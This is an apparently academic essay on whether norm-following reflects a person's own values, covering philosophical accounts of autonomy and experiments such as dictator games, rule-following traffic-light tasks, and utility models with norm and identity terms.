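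We can respect the daughter's decision and still doubt that she would make the same one if she had an income and a brother who did his share. That doubt is about how far her choice generalises, and it would be fair to have the same doubt about the employee. Diana Meyers describes a gentler way to pursue such doubts, used in some education programmes on female genital cutting. These programmes asked women to explore their own feelings about sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. The women could then decide for themselves whether the norm still seemed right.

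### Standards that also came from others

Suppose the daughter examines her sense of duty and approves of it. She judges it by her ideas of gratitude and of a good life, which she learned from the same parents. If she examines those ideas too, she will need further standards, which somebody also taught her. It is then hard to see how reflection could make a norm her own.

Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt. A second-order volition is just another desire, so a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings, and adding third-order desires wouldn't help. Frankfurt had answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires explains little.

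Decisiveness doesn't solve the problem of where a person's standards come from either. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to like the lives it assigns them, and these citizens could endorse their desires as decisively as anyone. Watson used this example against Frankfurt and admitted that it was an equally strong objection to his own theory. Frankfurt can consistently say that origins don't matter, as he did about the willing addict, but he then has to accept that a hypnotist could give someone new values overnight and they would count as her own.

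Watson has a partial answer. Nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she would have nothing left to judge them by. She can only use some of her values to question others. That explains how she can start to reflect even if she learned all her standards from other people, but it doesn't distinguish her from Huxley's citizens, who could do the same.

Christman can make that distinction because he excludes reflection that conditioning has distorted. But a person's own reflection can't settle which kinds of education distort it, so his theory needs an outside standard. This brings it closer to Stoljar's than it first appears. Stoljar ends the regress by judging the norm oppressive, though she too learned from others how to recognise oppression. Oshana avoids the regress, since power over one's life doesn't depend on reflection, but only by leaving aside whether the value is the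 person's own.

The objection goes too far if it requires standards that nobody taught, because then no one would have values of her own. A widow who defied the custom by wearing scarlet would have no more claim to her values than one who wore black. How people learn their values matters more. Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, which an upbringing can strengthen or damage. She and Marilyn Friedman both hold that autonomy comes in degrees. A daughter whose parents answered her objections, and who knew women who had chosen differently, has a better claim to call her sense of duty her own than one whose parents punished her for asking, even if both would now defend it in the same words.

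## Laboratory experiments that vary expectations, observation and rules

Experimenters can change what people expect of others, or who will find out what they did, and see whether they choose differently. This is simpler than testing whether a person raised differently would still believe in family duty, since nobody can rerun a childhood. Many of the experiments use the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other can't refuse the split.

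### What others do and what others approve of

People who expect others to share often share too, but the expectation may not be the cause. A generous person might assume that others are like her. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* points out, in relation to Bicchieri's theory, that a correlation between expectations and behaviour doesn't show that changing the expectations would change the behaviour. To test whether it would, an experimenter has to set participants' expectations.

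In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) pushed dictators' expectations in a dictator game towards fairness or selfishness. They varied what dictators believed other dictators did and what they believed other dictators thought one ought to do. When the two beliefs conflicted, dictators' choices followed what they expected others to do. Their beliefs about what others thought right made no significant difference once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for what they expected others to do.

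This fits Bicchieri's idea of a conditional preference, but it is weaker evidence that approval doesn't matter. A dictator who hears that most people approve of sharing may also conclude that most people share, and statistically controlling for beliefs about how many people share would then hide part of the effect of hearing that they approve. People can also infer approval from behavior. In a later experiment, people who had watched others break a rule judged breaking it less inappropriate.

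*Dictator Game Giving* (2014) describes a similar result from a study of diet. Adolescents ate more fruit after learning how much their peers ate, but not after learning how much their peers thought they ought to eat. The second message even lowered the amount of fruit they intended to eat.

Dictators may also copy others because they are unsure what the game is about, but they don't seem very eager to find out. In *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012), most dictators looked at information about others when it was free, and they were as likely to pick information about conduct as about opinions. More than 80% refused to pay even a very small amount for it. Some may have thought they already knew the norm, and others may have preferred not to learn that they ought to share.

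### Paying to leave before anyone knows

An observer would need to see a woman who wears a veil choose between communities with and without the norm to learn whether she wants to be rid of it. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave the dictators in a dictator game a small-scale version of that choice.

Experimenters asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 with an anonymous person in the room. After each student had written down a division, but before the other person had heard of the game, the experimenters offered to let the student take $9 and leave instead. The other person would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to divide.

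A dictator who cares only about how much money each person gets should refuse the offer to leave with $9, because she could stay and either keep all $10 or keep $9 and give the other person $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators (28%) took the $9, and nine of those 11 had been planning to give something.

The dictators who left may have only wanted to escape a difficult decision, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to take the offer. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with 45 more dictators. In a repeat of the original game, 9 of 21 left. In a private version, where the receiver would get any gift with a note calling it an additional payment and would never hear about the game, only 1 of 24 left. The decision was just as difficult and the offer was the same, so dictators probably left the original game because of what the receiver would know.

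Dana and colleagues suggest that a dictator loses utility when her gift differs from what she thinks the receiver expects:

U = 10 − m − a × |μ − m|

Here m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects, and a is how much she minds the difference. Suppose μ = 5 and a = 0.5. Keeping everything is worth 7.5 to her, giving half is worth 5, and leaving is worth 9, because the receiver then doesn't know about the game and expects no gift. With a = 2, the same options are worth 0, 5 and 9, so she would give half if she had to stay but would still rather leave. When μ = 5, anyone with a above 0.2 does best by leaving.

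The formula explains why some dictators left, but it does not easily explain why others stayed. Across both runs of the ordinary game, 43 of the 61 dictators planned to give something, and 26 of those stayed and gave it. According to the formula, a dictator who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations would save money by leaving, so some of the 26 probably wanted the receiver to have the money. In the private game, 13 of 24 dictators also gave something, even though the receiver would never know there had been a choice.

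The average gift was $2.67 in the repeat of the ordinary game and $1.79 in the private one, but there were so few dictators that the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better as evidence that some people give reluctantly than as a measure of how much expectations add to the average gift.

It also leaves open why the reluctant givers cared what the receiver knew. They may have wanted to avoid looking selfish, or to spare the receiver disappointment. *Facing expectations* concludes from other experiments that people dislike disappointing others. A dictator who leaves for that reason cares about the receiver's feelings, though not about the receiver's income, and Sen would call this sympathy.

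Dana and colleagues compare leaving the game to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a study by Samuel Gaertner in which white Americans received a call from a man whose voice suggested he was African American. He said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, then asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Someone who saw only the responses to his request would have overestimated how much the liberals wanted to help.

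### A rule with no purpose

A person can share money out of kindness as well as respect for a norm. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) removed kindness as a motive by giving people a rule that helped nobody. Participants at Maastricht University moved a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Each light turned green after five seconds, but they could walk on at any time. They started with €8 and lost €0.08 for every second they took, so waiting at all five lights cost about €2. The instructions stated: "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

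In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light task, 62.5% of participants waited at every light, although there were no cars and no penalties. Some might have waited because people usually stop at red lights. To test this, the researchers gave 48 other people the same task but replaced the sentence about the rule with a plain statement of when the lights would change. Only 12.5% of them waited at every light, so most of the obedience came from calling it a rule.

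The waiting times also helped to predict behaviour in games that did not involve traffic. In one, groups of four played ten rounds, and in each round every member had 50 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, so the group earned the most if everyone put in everything, but each member earned the most by putting in nothing. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had grouped longer waiters with each other and shorter waiters with each other, without telling the participants. Both kinds of group started by contributing about 58% of their tokens. By the last round, the longer waiters were contributing 64% and the shorter waiters 29%.

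When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov formed groups at random, waiting times didn't predict individual contributions, and cooperation declined as it usually does in this game. This suggests that people who waited longer weren't simply kinder, since kinder people should have contributed more in any group. The researchers concluded that rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do. The direct evidence for this was weaker, since people who waited longer responded only slightly more to what their group had contributed in the previous round (p = 0.078).

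In a dictator game with €16, people who waited longer tended to give more, though the correlation was small (0.19) and might have been due to chance (p = 0.061). The 10% of dictators who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the 10% who waited least, but each group had only seven people. In an ultimatum game, where the receiver can refuse the offer, people who waited longer and people who waited less made similar offers. This makes sense if those who waited less were afraid of rejection.

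Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that people differ in how much they mind breaking norms, and that these differences carry over from one setting to another. In their view, generosity in the laboratory often comes from a preference for following norms rather than for equal shares. The results support this general tendency, but the correlations are modest, so other motives could also explain much of the behavior.

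Waiting at the lights also doesn't show that a person likes waiting. Few people waited at every light when nobody called it a rule, and if the rule had been to walk on, the same person would presumably have walked. She prefers to do what the rule requires. This preference doesn't fit neatly into the division between private value and the influence of others' expectations. If she would obey the rule regardless of what others expected, her respect for rules seems to be a value of her own, but whoever makes the rule determines which act she chooses.

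### How much compliance is left

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people obey rules regardless of what others expect. They adapted the traffic-light task for a series of online experiments with about 14,000 participants. Their version had one light, which turned green after 12 seconds. Participants started with 20 units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit per second. They were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

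About two thirds of participants (65.6%) waited at the traffic light. Some may not have noticed that waiting cost them money, and the share was lower (57.8%) among participants who first had to answer questions about the payments. Nearly the same share (59.7%) waited in an abstract version with a cross and a grey waiting area instead of a traffic light. On average, those who followed the rule gave up almost half of what they could have earned.

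Gächter and colleagues then asked new participants whether they would follow the rule at five different levels of support for it. One group considered how many others disapproved of breaking the rule, and another how many others followed it. Their answers come close to a direct measurement of Bicchieri's conditional preferences:

| Response | Depending on how many disapprove of breaking the rule | Depending on how many follow the rule |
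|---|---|---|
| Follows at every level | 19% | 20% |
| Follows only above some level | 30% | 31% |
| Breaks the rule at every level | 29% | 34% |
| Other pattern | 22% | 15% |

So about three in ten had the kind of preference that Bicchieri describes, and two in ten followed the rule whatever others did or thought, like the people Nichols described in his objection to Bicchieri. The share who followed the rule rose from 35% to 56% as others' disapproval of breaking it went from the lowest level to the highest, and from 28.5% to 56% as others' compliance did. Approval clearly mattered here, unlike when Bicchieri and Xiao gave participants conflicting messages, perhaps because these participants didn't have to weigh it against news of what others did.

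Gächter and colleagues also showed participants the recorded movements of one to six earlier players, because answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what people do when they see others act. In a second round without such peers, 77% followed the rule, compared with 55% when participants watched six others break it. With two or more peers, a single rule-breaker lowered the rate by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey barely raised it. Participants who had seen others break the rule were also more likely to break it in a third round, when they were alone again.

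In the last series, Gächter and colleagues added the more familiar reasons for following rules one at a time:

| Situation | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Only the rule | 55% |
| Breaking it also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings for breaking it | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings for breaking it | 78% |

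A 10% risk of a penalty made little difference to obedience. At that risk, breaking the rule still earned more on average, about 90% of the maximum compared with roughly half for waiting. At a 90% risk, breaking the rule earned only about 10% of the maximum on average, and obedience rose by 16 points. But more than half of the participants had already followed the rule before there was any donation or penalty.

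In the version with only the rule, Gächter and colleagues estimate that 27% of people would follow it at every level of support, about half the share who actually followed it. They treat this 27% as an approximate measure of intrinsic respect for rules. The estimate relies on calling such rule-following "unconditional", which is too strong. The questions varied what other participants did and thought, but the experimenter always stated the rule and paid for the task, so someone who ignored the other participants could still have been doing what the experimenter wanted.

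Researchers usually regard participants' wish to please the experimenter as a flaw in an experiment. Gächter and colleagues, like Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, answer that they want to study this wish, because a rule is itself a demand. That is a good answer for rules set by an authority, such as a teacher or a tax office. It is less convincing for queuing or leaving the last apple, where no authority has stated a rule. Apparently "intrinsic" respect for rules may partly be respect for the person who announces them.

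### A promise and a day at the lake

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, the philosophers Messerli and Reuter, in *Decisions Against Preferences*, asked people whether they thought they were choosing the worse option. They present their results as evidence for Sen against Hausman. In their story, you have agreed to help a colleague or an acquaintance move furniture at ten o'clock. At eight, friends invite you to spend a beautiful summer day at a lake. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, "all things considered" and regardless of what they would decide, and then said what they would do.

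Messerli and Reuter's first study had 115 participants. Some were asked whether they would keep a promise to move furniture or go to the lake. For comparison, some chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, with no promise involved. About 31% of those who said they would move the furniture had rated the lake higher. Such mismatches were significantly less common in the holiday choice. Messerli and Reuter infer that people can choose against their preferences out of commitment, and that this can be reasonable.

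Participants may have rated only part of what mattered to them, thinking about how good each day would be and leaving the promise aside until they had to decide. To address this objection, Messerli and Reuter ran a second study with 98 people. Before rating the options, participants read that valuing something means considering all its positive and negative aspects and then making an overall judgement. Mismatches still appeared among 37% of the helpers in the acquaintance story and 26% in the colleague story.

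The new instructions don't fully meet the objection. They illustrated an overall judgement with a trip to Europe, where the good points included relaxation and new food, and the bad points were jet lag, missing loved ones and missing an important meeting. The example contained no promise, and a participant could easily conclude from it that "value" means how well things go for her. Participants also had to rate the options "independent of how you decide in the end", which may have encouraged them to set aside whatever would settle the decision. The rating question described the lake option as telling the colleague "that I cannot come", not as breaking a promise to him. Messerli and Reuter chose this wording because it was more neutral, and they planned to test others.

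Hausman could accept both studies' results and still say that the participants reported something narrower than their total ranking. The studies do show that a fair number of people see nothing odd in rating one option higher and choosing the other. This is a practical problem for anyone who uses ratings to predict choices, or choices to predict ratings. However, the choices were hypothetical, and some participants who said they would keep the promise to move furniture might have gone to the lake instead.

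### Norms in an anonymous laboratory

Participants in the other experiments gave up real but small sums: about fifty cents for the online participants who waited, about €2 for the students in Maastricht, and $1 for the dictators who left early. With so little at stake, even a weak wish to behave properly can decide the choice. The experiments show that many people have such a wish, but someone who gives up fifty cents to obey a pointless rule may not give up a week's wages to obey it.

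The games are also unfamiliar, which makes it hard to say who is conforming. In interviews afterwards, some of the dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiments said that one ought to keep all $10 and that others expected it. A dictator who thought so might have liked to share but kept the money to avoid looking foolish. By contrast, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov asked other participants to rate possible divisions in their own dictator game, and these raters found equal division clearly the most appropriate. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* argues that it is an overstatement to say that such experiments measure social norms, and that their contribution is a better understanding of how beliefs about norms, preferences and behaviour are connected.

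A larger difficulty is that people may not show their private values even when nobody is watching. Gächter and colleagues asked 99 people how most others would judge someone who broke the rule alone, anonymously and without harming anybody. About 90% thought others would find it at least somewhat inappropriate. People who are alone can still be affected by their beliefs about what others would think. Dana and colleagues cite Jon Elster's example of a person who wouldn't pick his nose in view of a passing train, although he will never meet the passengers.

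Removing the observers reduces the influence of others' expectations by an unknown amount and may not eliminate it. The average gift of $1.79 in the private dictator game is therefore not a reliable measure of the private value of giving. The receivers knew nothing, but the experimenters knew who had given what, and the dictators brought whatever they had learned about sharing.

Even choices made in perfect secrecy wouldn't settle what people genuinely prefer. Dana and colleagues recall Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible and used it to murder the king and take his throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, thinks anyone would do the same. But secrecy also makes it easier to give in to temptation, and people don't always approve of what tempts them. A student may go to the library because she knows she won't look at her phone while others around her are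 reading. She chooses to be observed, while some dictators paid to avoid it, and the hours she spends on her phone at home are not obviously better evidence of what she values than her hours of reading in the library.

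## Utility functions with terms for norms and identity

People's beliefs about others' opinions still affect them in private, so secrecy alone can't separate what someone likes from the norms she follows. Economists have instead tried to separate the two with a utility function that has one term for a person's tastes or earnings and another for the norm. They then look for evidence of how much each term matters to her. The coefficient on the norm term, called her norm weight, measures how much she would give up to comply. In Bicchieri's model, the norm weight k applies to the harm that a breach causes other players, while in the models below it applies to a person's self-image or to how appropriate an act is.

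### Identity as a source of utility

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, proposed that people gain or lose utility depending on how well their conduct fits their idea of who they are. They write the utility of a person j as

U_j = U_j(a_j, a₋ⱼ, I_j)

I_j = I_j(a_j, a₋ⱼ; c_j, ε_j, P)

- a_j is what person j does, and a₋ⱼ is what everyone else does. These acts determine what she consumes, as in ordinary economics, and can also affect her self-image.
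- I_j is her identity, or self-image.
- c_j is how she sorts people, herself included, into social categories such as "woman" or "professional". Some categories have higher status than others.
- ε_j stands for her given characteristics, such as her build, which may be close to the ideal for her category or far from it.
- P stands for prescriptions, which describe how people in each category should behave and what they should ideally be like.

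Akerlof and Kranton avoided the word "norm" because many economists used it for a rule that people obey to escape punishment. In their model, people follow prescriptions mostly to preserve their self-image. Breaking a prescription causes anxiety even if nobody retaliates.

In a simple game, everyone in a population thinks of themselves as Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. Some would rather do Activity Two. Each person gets V from the activity she prefers and nothing from the other. A Green who does Activity Two loses I_s in self-image. Her choice also threatens the self-image of the Green she is paired with, who loses I_o. He can restore it by retaliating, but then he loses c and she loses L.

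Suppose a woman likes Activity Two and V = 3. If I_s = 4, she does Activity One whatever her partner would do. If I_s = 2, her choice depends on whether he would retaliate. If he wouldn't, she does Activity Two and gets 1. If he would and L = 2, she does Activity One, because Activity Two would leave her with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

An observer who sees a Green doing Activity One therefore can't tell whether she likes it, would feel untrue to herself if she did anything else, or fears her partner's reaction. A high enough tax on retaliation would help separate these cases. Her partner's threat would no longer be credible, so the woman with I_s = 2 would switch to Activity Two, while the woman with I_s = 4 would keep doing Activity One.

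Akerlof and Kranton applied the model to work. In 1970, two thirds of either American women or American men would have had to change jobs for the two sexes to have the same mix of occupations. That share had hardly changed since the beginning of the century, but it fell to 53% by 1990. In the model, a woman loses I_s by doing a "man's job". Her male colleagues lose I_o, and they may harass her or refuse to train her, which makes everyone less productive. The firm can avoid this by changing which sex people associate with the job, though that is expensive. Horace Mann did something similar for elementary school teaching in nineteenth-century Massachusetts by arguing that women were gentler and had purer morals, while secondary teaching remained a job for men.

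Akerlof and Kranton see changing ideas about men and women as a major cause of the fall in occupational segregation by sex after 1970. If they are right, a woman who stayed out of carpentry in 1960 may well have liked the trade. Her choice shows only that she didn't like it enough to make up for the damage to her self-image and the treatment she expected.

Their survey evidence doesn't separate those two deterrents. They told 70 households in California about a carpenter who baits a new female colleague and asked why he might do it. Of the respondents, 84% thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine with a woman doing the same job, and 80% that he was afraid his male coworkers would tease him if he didn't join in. Respondents could accept both explanations, and they were guessing at somebody else's motives.

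### Two explanations for one return rate

As with the diner in the crowded canteen, one set of choices can't supply separate numbers for the taste and the norm. Suppose that 73% of diners return their trays in a hall where people expect it. With β = 1 in the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so returning the tray is worth 1 more to the average diner than leaving it. We can write this difference as

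U(return) − U(leave) = v + w × e

Here v is her private taste for returning trays and w is her norm weight. The number e is 1 where others expect her to return the tray and 0 where nobody does. In the first hall we learn only that v + w = 1, which fits these two diners equally well:

| Diner | Taste (v) | Norm weight (w) | Returns where others expect it | Returns where nobody expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
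| Likes returning trays | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Dislikes it but follows the norm | −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

We can separate v from w by observing a second hall, where nobody expects diners to return their trays. If 27% of diners return them there, the log-odds are −1, so v = −1 and w = 2. The average diner would rather leave her tray, but she returns it when the norm applies.

This conclusion assumes that diners have the same taste in both halls. If the rack in the second hall is across a wet courtyard, diners who don't care about the norm could have v = 1 in the first hall and v = −1 in the second. The two halls might also attract different people. A difference in β is less of a worry because it can't reverse a preference.

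The simple calculation also assumes that diners in the second hall feel no pressure from others' expectations. If they still feel half the pressure, so that e = 0.5, the same return rates imply w = 4 and v = −3. The average diner would then dislike returning trays three times as much as in the simple calculation. Some pressure could easily remain, since most people in the rule-following experiments thought others would disapprove of a breach that nobody saw.

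The calculation also counts internalised norms as taste. Suppose a diner dislikes walking to the rack, which contributes −1 to her v, but her upbringing makes her feel guilty about leaving a tray anywhere, which adds 1.5. Her v is then 0.5. If she also returns her tray 73% of the time in the first hall, her w is only 0.5, and she returns it 62% of the time in the second. These numbers correctly predict what she would do if other people's expectations vanished, but we can't tell from them whether her guilt is a value of her own.

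Finally, the average diner's mild dislike of returning trays and moderate norm weight may not describe any actual person. The same two rates would appear if 27% of people always returned their trays, 46% did so only where others expected it, and 27% never did. An economist would have to follow the same people from hall to hall to find out.

### Measuring what a group finds appropriate

Economists can also measure the norm directly, by asking people about it. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, used this utility function:

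u(act) = V(money from the act) + γ × N(act)

N is how appropriate people collectively consider the act, from −1 to 1, and γ is the norm weight. To measure N, Krupka and Weber had 199 people at American universities read about a dictator game and rate every possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). The experimenters then picked one choice at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. A participant who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but thought that others would condemn it, had the best chance of being paid by condemning it too. The ratings therefore measure what people think the shared view is rather than their own views.

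Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a later paper with the same main title, collected appropriateness ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. The ratings were stable across the three groups, which suggests that people don't simply rate as appropriate whatever suits them.

Krupka and Weber compared two games with the same possible outcomes. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. People judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it:

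| Final division (dictator, other) | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

These small differences can change what a person does. A dictator might value one point of appropriateness at $2.90. In the standard game, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.90 = 7.68 to her and an equal split is worth 7.52, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, the same two outcomes are worth 7.39 and 7.70, so she takes nothing and both players keep their $5. An observer who saw only the final sums would think she had changed her mind about sharing, but her interest in money and her norm weight are the same in both games.

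Krupka and Weber then fitted the function to the choices of other students and to data from earlier experiments, including the one in which some dictators paid $1 to leave before the recipient knew about the game. They found that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, and that this figure was fairly constant across experiments. This consistency is the most persuasive part of their work, because a constant weight lets an economist collect ratings for a new game and predict what people will do in it. That would be impossible if the norm term merely captured whatever the rest of the function failed to explain. However, all of these experiments were versions of the dictator game with small sums of money.

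The function also has no term for a person's own convictions. Someone who shares equally because she thinks it right, and would do so even in a society where no one else did, appears in the data to have a large γ.

### A person's own view beside the shared one

d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Social Norms with Private Values*, modelled a person's own view separately. Their dictator has a target gift N, which combines three things:

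N = (1 − a − b) × r + a × E(r) + b × E(x)

Here r is the gift she thinks right, E(r) is her belief about what others think right, and E(x) is her belief about what others actually give. The weight a applies to E(r) and b to E(x), which Bicchieri calls normative and empirical expectations. She gives her target N minus θ, or nothing if N − θ is negative, where θ measures how much her own gain matters to her. Suppose she thinks €5 is right, believes that others approve of €3 and expects them to give €2. With a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and θ = 1, her target is €3.80 and she would like to give €2.80, or €3 if gifts must be in whole euros.

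To test the model, d'Adda and colleagues ran experiments with 686 students in Milan. The dictator had €10 and the experimenters doubled whatever she gave, which made the fair gift less obvious. Before deciding, each student saw a chart of earlier participants' opinions about the proper gift. The researchers selected real opinions that averaged €4.32 for one group and €0.63 for another. Students who saw the lower opinions gave about €1.40 less, a drop of almost half.

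Other students reported their beliefs after seeing the same charts. The chart with the lower average reduced E(r) from €4.02 to €1.90 and E(x) from €2.35 to €1.26. It also reduced r, the gift students themselves thought right, from €3.64 to €3.09, so the charts changed private values as well as beliefs about other people. d'Adda and colleagues think the effect on gifts came mainly through E(r), which changed most, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the three beliefs, and they did not estimate a and b.

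When students had to report their beliefs before playing, the chart no longer affected the average gift. One explanation d'Adda and colleagues offer is that thinking about what was right made students pay more attention to their own values. If so, asking people about their values can change how much those values influence their next choice.

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, did estimate the weights. Their utility function is

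U(act) = m × money + γ × S(act) + δ × P(act)

S is how appropriate a person believes society finds the act, and P is how appropriate she finds it herself. In Cologne, 250 people rated the possible choices in four games both ways. They gave their S ratings through a version of Krupka and Weber's method, and their P ratings in response to a plain request for honest opinions. The two ratings differed in about half of all cases. About four weeks later, the same people played the games for money in a laboratory.

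Two of these were the ordinary dictator game and a version in which a tax took 40% of any gift. In the ultimatum game, the researchers studied the lowest offer that each responder would accept. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker could pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator. These are the estimated weights when choices were private. The last column divides the weight on personal norms by the weight on money:

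| Game | Money, per euro | Social norm | Personal norm | Value of one point of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.40 | €1.92 |
| Dictator with tax | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.77 | €2.26 |
| Ultimatum | 0.51 | 0.56 (not significant) | 0.82 | €1.59 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.71 | €0.72 |
| All four | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.93 | €2.11 |

In the estimate for all four games, when a person rates an act one point higher by her own standards, the odds that she chooses it are about 2.5 times as high, other things equal. For one point on the social scale, the odds are about 1.7 times as high. So most people in these games were not simply doing what they thought society wanted.

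The norm weight looks less constant here than it did in Krupka and Weber's dictator games. The last column shows that the same people valued a point at €2.26 in one game and €0.72 in another, though some of that difference may be statistical noise.

Bašić and Verrina also told some groups at the start that each person would later have to stand up, give their first name and read out their choices. In a joint estimate for all games, the weight on social norms rose from 0.37 in private to 1.12 in public. The weight on personal norms rose from 0.90 to 0.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase in the social weight came from the two dictator games, with no clear change in the other two. Since publicity affected one weight and not the other, the two ratings probably measure different motives.

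People may have given high personal ratings to whatever they felt like doing. Bašić and Verrina tested this by removing each person's highest-rated choices from the data, and personal ratings still predicted what people chose among the rest. In a further experiment, personal norms also predicted behaviour when the experimenters could not link choices to names. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone's personal norms, so these weights measure how well a person's convictions predict her behaviour, and something else about her could be causing both.

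A large δ also doesn't show where a conviction came from. Bašić and Verrina describe personal norms as the product of a person's social interactions and experiences, but they measured them at only one point in time. In a separate set of ratings, the gap between personal and social norms changed direction from game to game, so personal norms could not be worked out by applying a fixed correction to social ones. People thought keeping money in the dictator game was more acceptable than they believed society did, but they were stricter about lying for profit than they believed society was.

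### How people might judge what is appropriate

If economists have to measure the norm separately in each situation, they can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by pointing to a norm. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, the economists behind the traffic-light task, accept this criticism in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (2021) and propose a rule for predicting appropriateness ratings. For each outcome, they add up how much better off each person would have been under every alternative that person would have preferred. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the lowest total. If a dictator keeps all $10, the recipient could have had $1 more, $2 more, and so on up to $10 more, for a total of 55. With an equal split, each player could have had $1 to $5 more, so the total is 15 + 15 = 30, the lowest of any whole-dollar division.

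Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, starts from the question "What if everyone did that?" A person's utility is

u = (1 − κ) × her payoff + κ × her payoff if everyone acted as she does

The second part also ranks acts by how appropriate they are. In Bicchieri's game, each of the two diners gets 2 if both clear, 1 if neither does, and 4 if she leaves while the other clears. If κ = 0.75 and the other diner clears, clearing is worth 2 to the first diner and leaving is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, so she clears.

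Juan-Bartroli proves that this function represents the same preferences as one with a norm term and a norm weight of κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 in this example. The predicted choices are therefore the same whether we describe the diner as giving weight to what people find appropriate or as imagining what would happen if everyone left their trays. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change the diner's beliefs about what others approve of without changing the payoffs. D'Adda and colleagues did roughly that, and the fall in gifts suggests that their students weren't only considering what would happen if everyone did the same.

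Juan-Bartroli tested the theory with new ratings for seven pairs of situations and got mixed results. The theory correctly predicted how ratings changed when the recipient had earned the money. But participants still rated an equal split highest when the dictator had done more of the work, and they approved of contributions to a common pot even when these wasted money. Simple versions of both theories also treat giving everything away as no better than keeping everything, but Krupka and Weber's raters scored giving everything away at 0.18 and keeping everything at −0.80.

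Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, treats judging appropriateness as inference about a standard that nobody observes directly, such as the proper size of a gift. Everyone shares a rough initial view of the standard and receives a private cue, perhaps from memory or gut feeling. A person's own value is her best estimate of the standard, and the perceived norm is her best estimate of other people's estimates. Suppose the shared initial view is €4, her cue points to €8, and she trusts the two equally. She will think €6 is right. She also expects other people's cues to average €6, but because they will combine those cues with the initial view of €4, she expects them to think €5 is right.

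Lin's model is purely theoretical, but it could explain why the students in Milan changed their own view of the right gift. If they weren't sure what was right, other people's opinions were evidence about it. Someone who gives less after seeing such evidence may have learned from it rather than given in to pressure. An economist who attributed the whole change to the norm term would be treating what the giver learned as social pressure.

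### What the norm term stands for

Suppose we know that a diner has v = −1 and w = 2. The norm term could still be something she values or a cost she bears. These two readings imply different levels of utility, taking her utility from leaving a tray where there is no norm as zero:

| Situation | Return the tray | Leave the tray |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | −1 | 0 |
| Norm, if she values complying | 1 | 0 |
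| Norm, if she suffers for not complying | −1 | −2 |

Under either reading, returning the tray is better by 1 where the norm exists, so she returns it 73% of the time. But the norm raises the utility of her best outcome from 0 to 1 if she values complying, and lowers it from 0 to −1 if she is avoiding embarrassment. Measuring w more precisely wouldn't show which reading is right, because the Boltzmann formula uses only differences in utility. Krupka and Weber's scale, which runs from −1 for bad acts to 1 for good ones, doesn't show this either, because adding a point to every rating would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

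As with the woman who wears a veil, a person's choice between places with and without the norm would help to show whether she conforms to gain something or to avoid a loss. The dictators who paid $1 to leave their game were apparently avoiding a loss. Many people may have both motives, and Akerlof and Kranton's utility function allows for both gains and losses in identity.

The term might also be just a number that makes the predictions come out right, without corresponding to anything the person wants or fears. Akerlof and Kranton allow for this, since they don't assume that people know why they choose as they do. Juan-Bartroli's proof shows how easily one pattern of choice can have two psychological descriptions. Understanding Society's *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) agrees that identities and normative commitments affect what people do, but doubts that adding identity "utilities"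 to a larger function adequately represents them.

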